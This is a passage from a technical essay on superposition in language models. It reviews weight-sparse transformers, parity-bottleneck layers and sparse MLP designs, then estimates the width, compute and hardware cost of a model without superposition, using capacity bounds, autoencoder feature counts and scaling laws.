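The models also still have some superposition. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be advantageous, in which case training would always produce it. Or the models may still be too narrow, since they are only thousands of dimensions wide, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents.

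One could test this by widening a model further while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The smearing should fade if it happened because the model was too narrow, and persist if it is useful. But if the weights are stored as ordinary matrices, a model 2 million wide would have about a million times as many matrix entries as one 2,048 wide.

Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models mostly to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. Such a sparse model needn't be competitive, and could cover only a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception.

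### How much mixing did the sparse weights remove?

The 16-fold figure measures circuit size, which is an unreliable proxy for superposition. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, one of which was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

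Drori then searched for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule, which was to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the full model had no reason to have learned any such rule. (The real pronoun task needed about ten.)

Circuits for real tasks could also be misleading. In one task, a sentence contains two names and the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average.

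A small circuit can be partly an artefact of the search used to find it. Drori blames the search for these results and doesn't count them against weight-sparse training itself. The experiments also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. For each weight, they set it to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognize such places. They then restored the weight only where the program found a match. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. A result counted as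 reliable only if it held up across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and a type of training text. Sparse training raised the share about sixfold. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

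Most nonzero weights still failed the test, but this doesn't mean that 85 or 90% of them are in superposition. Some have effects too small to measure reliably. Others may follow patterns that don't show up in the eight tokens of context the language model was given on either side. The test is better evidence of a difference between sparse and dense models than of how much mixing is left.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also mention that Drori's sparse model keeps a dense output layer, which recovers some of the capability lost in fully sparse training. Part of that loss may therefore have come from making every matrix sparse, including ones where sparsity brought little benefit.

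### Parity bottlenecks

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller penalty in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their ParityTransformer keeps its weights dense but restricts the input to each MLP layer. A bottleneck rewrites that input as a sum of 48 directions, which it selects from a fixed list of about 33,000. The MLP layer receives nothing else, so it can't use a feature that is missing from the list. This is like building a sparse autoencoder into the model before training instead of fitting one afterwards.

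A learned list of this size would take a lot of memory in every layer. Mack and colleagues avoid storing it by calculating each direction from the feature's number. Feature 13, for example, is 1101 in binary. Each coordinate of the direction has its own fixed selection of these bits, and is positive if those bits contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. A coordinate that uses the first, second and last bits gets three ones, so it is negative. With well-chosen selections, no two directions in a stream of 2,048 dimensions have a dot product above 0.05.

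On each token, the bottleneck scores only some of the 33,000 features. It first keeps the 16 strongest of the stream's own coordinates, then scores a limited group of further features linked to each.

The table shows the cost for the two-level version of the design. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of dense model | 3.135 | 2.828 |
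| Loss of ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Training tokens, dense model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Ratio of training tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Combined cost ratio | 13.8 | 8.2 |

Mack and colleagues summarize this as 8 to 14 times the training compute of a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from slower learning, and much less from extra arithmetic. The ratio is lower for the larger model, and matching the losses exactly would widen that difference a little, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

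The ratio also depends heavily on how the baseline was trained. Another dense run, with a learning-rate schedule meant for 26 billion tokens, took 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss. Compared with that run, the ParityTransformer used only about 2.9 times as many tokens. Mack and colleagues use the 3-billion-token run because it completed its schedule, which makes the comparison fairer to the dense model.

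They also conclude that the bottleneck sets no obvious limit on capability. I am more cautious, because 3 billion tokens is very little training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that a ParityTransformer, however long it trains, can match a fully trained dense model of the same size.

The ParityTransformer also has much superposition by design. The larger model has about 16 listed features for every dimension of its stream, and the smaller one about 32. The overlaps are small and known in advance, and only 48 features are active at once. If those had equal strengths and random signs, a reading would typically be off by about 15% of a feature's strength. The neurons inside the MLP layers can mix features as freely as in any dense model, and the attention layers have no bottleneck. In return for its drawbacks, the design therefore provides a known list of features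 but does not remove superposition.

That list has some advantages over an autoencoder fitted to a dense model. Mack and colleagues needed fewer feature edits to change the model's answers on three standard tasks, and found almost no feature absorption. But automatically written descriptions were less accurate for the built-in features than for the latents of ordinary autoencoders.

### A wide layer with eight active neurons

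In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to measuring a width multiple in a language model. They trained 35 small transformers on short children's stories, each with five layers and a residual stream 256 wide. The models differed in the number of neurons per MLP layer and in how many could be active on each token. The main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, and on each token all but the eight with the largest activations are set to zero.

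This model needed eight times the width of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer to reach the same loss. The readability comparison used a language model to describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then predict from that description whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
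| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons. But the score shares a weakness with the SoLU test, because the examples on which a neuron fires are drawn mainly from its stronger activations.

The model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model of equal loss, but uses only about three times as many multiplications per token, counting the weights in the MLP and attention layers. It has to compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the largest, but only eight neurons contribute to the layer's output. By the same count, it has 5.7 times as many parameters as the dense model.

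Korznikov and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models. If $M$ is the width of the MLP layer relative to the stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons, the loss is roughly

$$1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

By this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width. The researchers see this as a route to larger readable models. But children's stories use a small vocabulary and little factual knowledge, so a model of ordinary text would presumably need many more rare features, and perhaps more features active at once.

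They then did the reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. The dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's output with a normalized squared error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed sparse neurons for body parts, expressions of time and other concepts.

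This would be expected if dense layers simulate wider sparse ones, and here the wider layer actually exists. But the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one, so a dense layer trained on text from the start might not compute the same features.

Superposition remains in the residual stream, as in the expert models, where each layer's 8,192 neurons write to only 256 dimensions. Removing this overlap would require a wider stream, which the eightfold figure doesn't include.

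### What else the prices include

All three recent designs have had trouble with dead units, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons. As many as 90% of the features died in early versions of the ParityTransformer, until Mack and colleagues standardized the scores used to select them. In Korznikov and colleagues' widest model with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons were dead. Dead units take up width and compute but contribute nothing, so readable models seem to need more of both than they actually do.

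Engineering also affects speed. An ordinary learned bottleneck slowed the 1.3-billion-parameter model by a factor of 3.15, compared with 1.22 for the parity version. For the small three-level model, the factors were 16.4 and 2.06.

In the comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train new models a downside of the weight-sparse work, which did not mainly aim for low cost. The team accepts this downside because the circuits come out so clean. Sparse weights rule out interference weights, the accidental connections between unrelated features whose directions overlap.

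Better methods could therefore achieve the same readability with a smaller penalty, and in that sense the figures are upper bounds. Removing superposition altogether could carry a larger penalty than these figures, because every design left some in place and the toy models suggest that the first reductions carry the smallest penalty.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how well one can decode an ordinary model instead. Korznikov and colleagues tested decoding methods on their sparse model, where the neurons' true output directions are known. They gave a sparse autoencoder the correct numbers of total and active latents, but its directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. So decoding a model after training can miss a lot even under favourable conditions.

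*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as autoencoder features are. If that holds up, ordinary models already provide some of what low-superposition models offer, although a sparse circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

The recent figures, including those for the mixture-of-experts models Monet and MoE-X, all come from models far smaller than frontier models. Only SoLU reached 50 billion parameters, and at that size most of its advantage in readable neurons had disappeared.

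## How much width and compute a superposition-free model would need

The rival views imply very different sizes for a superposition-free model. The width multiple, $k$, is how many times wider a layer would have to be to match the original with one neuron per feature. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, $k$ can be 1 if the layer has at most 10,000 useful features and training mixed them by accident. If it has a million useful features and the model needs nearly all of them, $k$ is about 100. Most estimates of $k$ therefore come from estimating the number of features.

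### What the capacity theorems allow

Adler and Shavit's upper bound says that a layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, if one architecture has to handle every task in a family. For 10,000 neurons, $n^2$ is 100 million and the base-2 logarithm is 13.3, which gives about 7.5 million features. A layer with one neuron per feature would be 750 times wider. The construction by Hänni and colleagues emulates circuits of width about $n^{3/2}$, which is 1 million here, or 100 times the width of the original layer.

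Both figures leave out constants that matter a lot. With 16 bits per weight, the ceiling rises to about 65 million features and $k$ to 6,500. But Adler and Shavit's construction, with its constants set to 1, fits only about 300,000 features into 10,000 neurons, for a $k$ of 30. The ceiling also assumes twice as many weights as a 10,000-neuron MLP layer has in a standard transformer, where the layer reads from and writes to a residual stream about 2,500 wide and so has about 50 million weights.

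The estimate of 1 million also assumes that almost nothing is active. The width that Hänni and colleagues need grows with the square of the number of active features, $s$, so the circuit they can emulate has a width of about

$$\left(\frac{n}{s^2}\right)^{3/2}=\frac{n^{3/2}}{s^3}.$$

The guarantee gives a width of 125,000 with two active features and 8,000 with five, and 8,000 is narrower than the layer itself. A real layer probably has far more than five active features. Real layers may do better than the guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect a multiple of 100 in a language model. The $n^2/\log n$ ceiling doesn't have this problem, because it already holds when only two features are active.

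However, an upper bound gives only the most that a layer could compute. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of the number of features it computes. That would follow if trained networks ran close to capacity, but nobody has shown that they do.

Limits on storage are even less useful for estimating how many neurons a model would need, because they are too sensitive to the readout threshold. Li and colleagues show that the number of features whose ANDs can be read from a layer grows exponentially with the ratio of its width to the number of active features. In their formulas, moving the threshold from its best value to the midpoint reduces this capacity to its fourth root, for example from a trillion features to a thousand.

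### Counting features with dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a direct count of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream midway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
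| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

If the residual stream were 10,000 wide, 11.7 million features would give a $k$ of about 1,200. The width is an assumption, because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size. This $k$ would apply to the residual stream, which collects features from many layers, and not to the neurons of any one layer.

Subtracting the dead latents could leave out some very rare features, since a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. But most dead latents probably result from the training method. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 with only 7% dead, which leaves about 15 million. Without their two fixes, up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries were dead.

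The number of live latents is not a lower bound on the number of features, because several latents can stand for one feature or for none. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary with 593 latents clustered around a single direction. Replacing the activations along that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. When Braun and others trained the dictionary to preserve the output as well, only two latents remained near that direction. Readability doesn't show that a latent stands for a feature either, since in one test a dictionary with frozen random directions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for a trained one.

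Nor is it an upper bound. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get a latent of their own. They thought their largest dictionary was probably "orders of magnitude short", as Adler and Shavit quote them. Adler and Shavit themselves put large models at hundreds of millions of features or more. At 100 million, $k$ would be 10,000. (That exceeds the 7.5 million features that one layer of this width could compute, but a residual stream can accumulate features from many layers.)

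Reconstruction error gives some idea of what dictionaries miss. Shi and colleagues cite a fit by Engels and others for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which a dictionary with $D$ latents fails to explain a share

$$0.186+2.708\,D^{-0.317}$$

of the variation in the activations. This comes to 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Halving the part that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents, and by this formula the other 18.6% never goes away. Some of that remainder may not consist of sparse features at all, so we can't convert it into a number of missing ones. Another measure comes from an 18-layer model in which Ameisen and others replaced the MLP layers with a dictionary of 10 million latents. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths from input to output still passed through what the dictionary had left out.

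Bereska and colleagues come closest to publishing a width multiple for a language model. They describe their effective number of features as the minimum number of neurons needed to avoid interference. For an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, their plot peaks at 10,000 effective features, which they give as 20 times the number of neurons, implying a width of about 500. But in the text they report 5,600 effective features for the same layer, out of 21,000 latents that fire at all. Dividing these three counts by the implied width gives a multiple $k$ of 20, 11 or 42.

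The higher count may be closer to what a monosemantic layer needs, because the effective count gives little weight to rare features, which would still need their own neurons. Absolute counts also depend on the autoencoder. On a small artificial task, the count kept rising with dictionary size under a weak sparsity penalty and levelled off under a stronger one. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

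### Matching the loss

Scaling laws offer a way to estimate $k$ without a dictionary. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, loss falls as $1/n$ for a layer with strong superposition and as $n'^{-(a-1)}$ for a layer of width $n'$ that drops rare features, if the feature of rank $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$. Ignoring constants, the two losses are equal when

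$$n'^{-(a-1)}=n^{-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n'=n^{1/(a-1)}.$$

For $a=1.5$, the superposed layer has a loss of 0.0001 in these units. The other layer's loss is $1/\sqrt{n'}$, so it needs 100 million neurons to match, and $k$ is 10,000.

The formula holds only for $a$ between 1 and 1.5. Above 1.5, the strong-superposition exponent is $2(a-1)$ instead of 1, so both layers improve faster and the required width stays at $n^2$. At $a=2$, the formula would give $k=1$, wrongly implying that superposition has no benefit.

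| $a$ | Exponent without superposition | Exponent with superposition | Neurons needed | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | $10^{40}$ | $10^{36}$ |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | $10^{16}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $10^{8}$ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | $10^{8}$ | 10,000 |

The value $n^2$ has a geometric explanation. In the toy models, a layer with $n$ dimensions represented about $n^2/2$ features with strong, nearly perpendicular directions, provided there were that many features. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 50 million features, so a layer without superposition would need 50 million neurons to represent them.

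The huge numbers near $a=1$ come from assuming an endless list of features. No layer needs more neurons than there are features, so the requirement can't exceed the length of the list. Suppose there are 100 million features and $a$ is exactly 1. A layer that keeps the $n'$ most common ones misses a share of about

$$\frac{\ln(10^8/n')}{\ln 10^8}$$

of all feature appearances. Reducing that share to 1 in 10,000 takes 99.8% of the features. So for slowly falling frequencies the scaling law only says that the layer needs a neuron for nearly every feature, and we are back to counting them.

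The constants can also change the answer greatly. If interference causes ten times as much loss relative to dropped features as the formula assumes, the requirement falls by a factor of $10^{1/(a-1)}$. This factor is 10 billion at $a=1.1$ and 100 at $a=1.5$, where it reduces $k$ from 10,000 to 100.

Token frequencies have an $a$ close to 1, but the number of tokens is known. If the only features were 50,000 tokens, a residual stream 10,000 wide would need to be at most five times as wide. The much larger multiples require internal features to follow a similar law over a much larger number of features, which is plausible but has not been measured.

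### From width to cost

The resources a wide layer needs vary greatly with how it is built. The example is again an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a stream 2,500 wide, so each neuron has 2,500 incoming and 2,500 outgoing weights. The table uses $k=100$ and 16-bit weights.

| Design | Nonzero weights | Multiplications per token | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 50 million | 50 million | 0.1 GB |
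| Hidden layer 100 times wider, dense | 5 billion | 5 billion | 10 GB |
| Hidden layer and stream 100 times wider, dense | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1,000 GB |
| Both 100 times wider, nonzero weights held at 50 million | 50 million | 50 million if the hardware skips zeros, otherwise 500 billion | about 0.2 GB |
| Hidden layer 100 times wider, only active neurons run | 5 billion | 1.5 million, plus the search for active neurons | 10 GB |

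Widening only the hidden layer by a factor of $k$ multiplies compute by $k$, but the features of a million neurons are still represented in a residual stream of 2,500 dimensions. If the stream must also be free of superposition, both dimensions of each weight matrix grow, and compute rises by a factor of $k^2$.

Holding the number of nonzero weights fixed avoids this growth in principle. At $k=100$, each neuron has 50 nonzero weights. That is enough only if each feature the neuron needs is stored in a single coordinate of the stream, because reading a feature spread over 2,500 coordinates could take all 2,500 weights. The stream therefore has to be wide as well. Recording which 1 in 10,000 positions are nonzero takes about 15 bits per nonzero weight, which roughly doubles the memory.

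In this design, $k$ can't exceed about 1,700. A neuron that computes an AND needs at least two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so 50 million nonzero weights are enough for at most about 17 million such neurons. At $k = 750$, the value from the ceiling, each neuron has between six and seven weights on average. The scaling-law estimate of $k = 10{,}000$ exceeds the limit, since it would leave an average of only half a weight per neuron.

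The last design is the idealized network from Elhage and colleagues, who described it as a lower bound on the compute needed and said it was probably too optimistic. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token. In the example layer, 300 active dedicated neurons would take 1.5 million multiplications, 3% of the original layer's. But finding those 300 requires computing every neuron's input, which takes 2.5 billion multiplications, 50 times as many as the original layer uses.

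Expert models avoid most of that search by choosing whole blocks. At $k=100$, a router that runs 1% of the neurons keeps the arithmetic the same as in the original layer, apart from the routing, but all the weights must still be stored. One layer takes 10 GB at $k=100$ and 75 GB at $k=750$, which would nearly fill an 80 GB NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip. At $k=10{,}000$ it takes a terabyte, and a model has dozens of layers.

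### What the hardware can skip

The design that holds nonzero weights fixed runs inefficiently on current chips because its zeros fall in irregular places, even though it looks like the best design in the table. Gao and colleagues report that an H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, the units built for multiplying dense matrices, and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Multiplications with scattered weights usually have to run on the slower units, so each useful one takes at least 16 times as long.

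By those peak figures, a matrix should run faster on the slower units once fewer than about 6% of its weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that this happened only below about 1%. At that point, one scattered weight takes as long as 100 entries of a dense matrix. The sparse layer in the table would therefore take roughly 100 times as long as the original, although it does the same number of useful multiplications. Even with suitable software, a model that needs as many nonzero weights as a dense one would stay near the low end of the measured compute gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

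The regular pattern that Kong and colleagues tried, with two zeros in every four weights, doesn't close this gap. It lets the chip skip only half the weights, which at best doubles its speed, and Gao and colleagues generally saw a smaller gain. That makes little difference when 99.99% of the weights are zero.

Gao and colleagues argue that no future chip could close the gap completely. Dense hardware fetches weights in solid tiles and reuses each tile many times. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile of 128 by 256 weights contains only about 33 useful ones, so nearly all of the memory traffic is wasted. The alternative is to send each weight to its multiplier individually, but that requires wiring from any place to any other, which takes up chip area that a dense design can fill with multipliers.

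I find this a convincing argument that some gap will always remain, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. The factor of 16 reflects how NVIDIA divided up one chip, and a chip designed for scattered weights might do much better.

Training is harder still, because sparse weights simplify only two of the three equally large matrix multiplications in a dense layer's training step. The third calculates how to change each weight, and it still multiplies two dense matrices because a weight that is zero now might need to become nonzero. If only the hidden layer is 100 times wider, this multiplication takes about 33 times as much arithmetic as the whole original step. If the stream is also widened by the same factor, it takes over 3,000 times as much. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this calculation or spreading it over many steps, and they consider the engineering problems tractable.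 They are also interested in mixture-of-experts models with sparse weights, which would skip whole blocks and have few connections inside each block.

### The estimates compared

Only one of the estimates below comes from training matched language models. In that experiment, Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times the width to match a dense model on children's stories. If the same ratio holds, a layer of 10,000 neurons would need 80,000. A multiple that small is practical even with dense layers. At a multiple of 100, a designer would want a mixture-of-experts design or much better sparse hardware. At 10,000, each layer would have a terabyte of weights even with an ideal router. The fourth position's doubts about the feature list therefore matter in practice, because whether anyone could build the model depends on whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a hundred million.

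| Basis of the estimate | Neurons needed | $k$ | Main assumptions | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more useful features than neurons | 10,000 | 1 | All the mixing is accidental, and better training removes it | Incidental mixing |
| Tokens as the only features | 50,000 | 5 | Applies to the stream at the output; internal features need no extra room | Removal is affordable |
| Matched models on children's stories | 80,000 | 8 | The ratio carries over to larger models and ordinary text; the stream stays in superposition | Effect of dense architectures |
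| Latents in Pythia-70M | 110,000 to 420,000 | 11 to 42 | The ratio carries over from a tiny model; the autoencoder found real features | No well-defined target, since one layer gives several answers |
| $n^{3/2}$ construction | 1 million | 100 | Very few active features; constants ignored | Superposition is necessary at fixed width |
| $n^2/\log n$ ceiling | 7.5 million | 750 | The layer is at full capacity for arbitrary tasks; constants ignored | Superposition is necessary at fixed width, but less clearly at fixed nonzero parameters |
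| Live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet | 11.7 million | 1,200 | The stream is 10,000 wide; each latent is one feature and none are missing | Necessary if the latents are features, otherwise no well-defined target |
| Scaling laws, $a=1.5$ | 100 million | 10,000 | The toy laws hold for internal features; at least 100 million features; constants ignored | Superposition is necessary at any realistic budget |
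| Scaling laws, $a$ near 1 | Nearly one per feature | Unknown | As above, with slowly falling frequencies | Necessary if the list is long, but the list is undefined |
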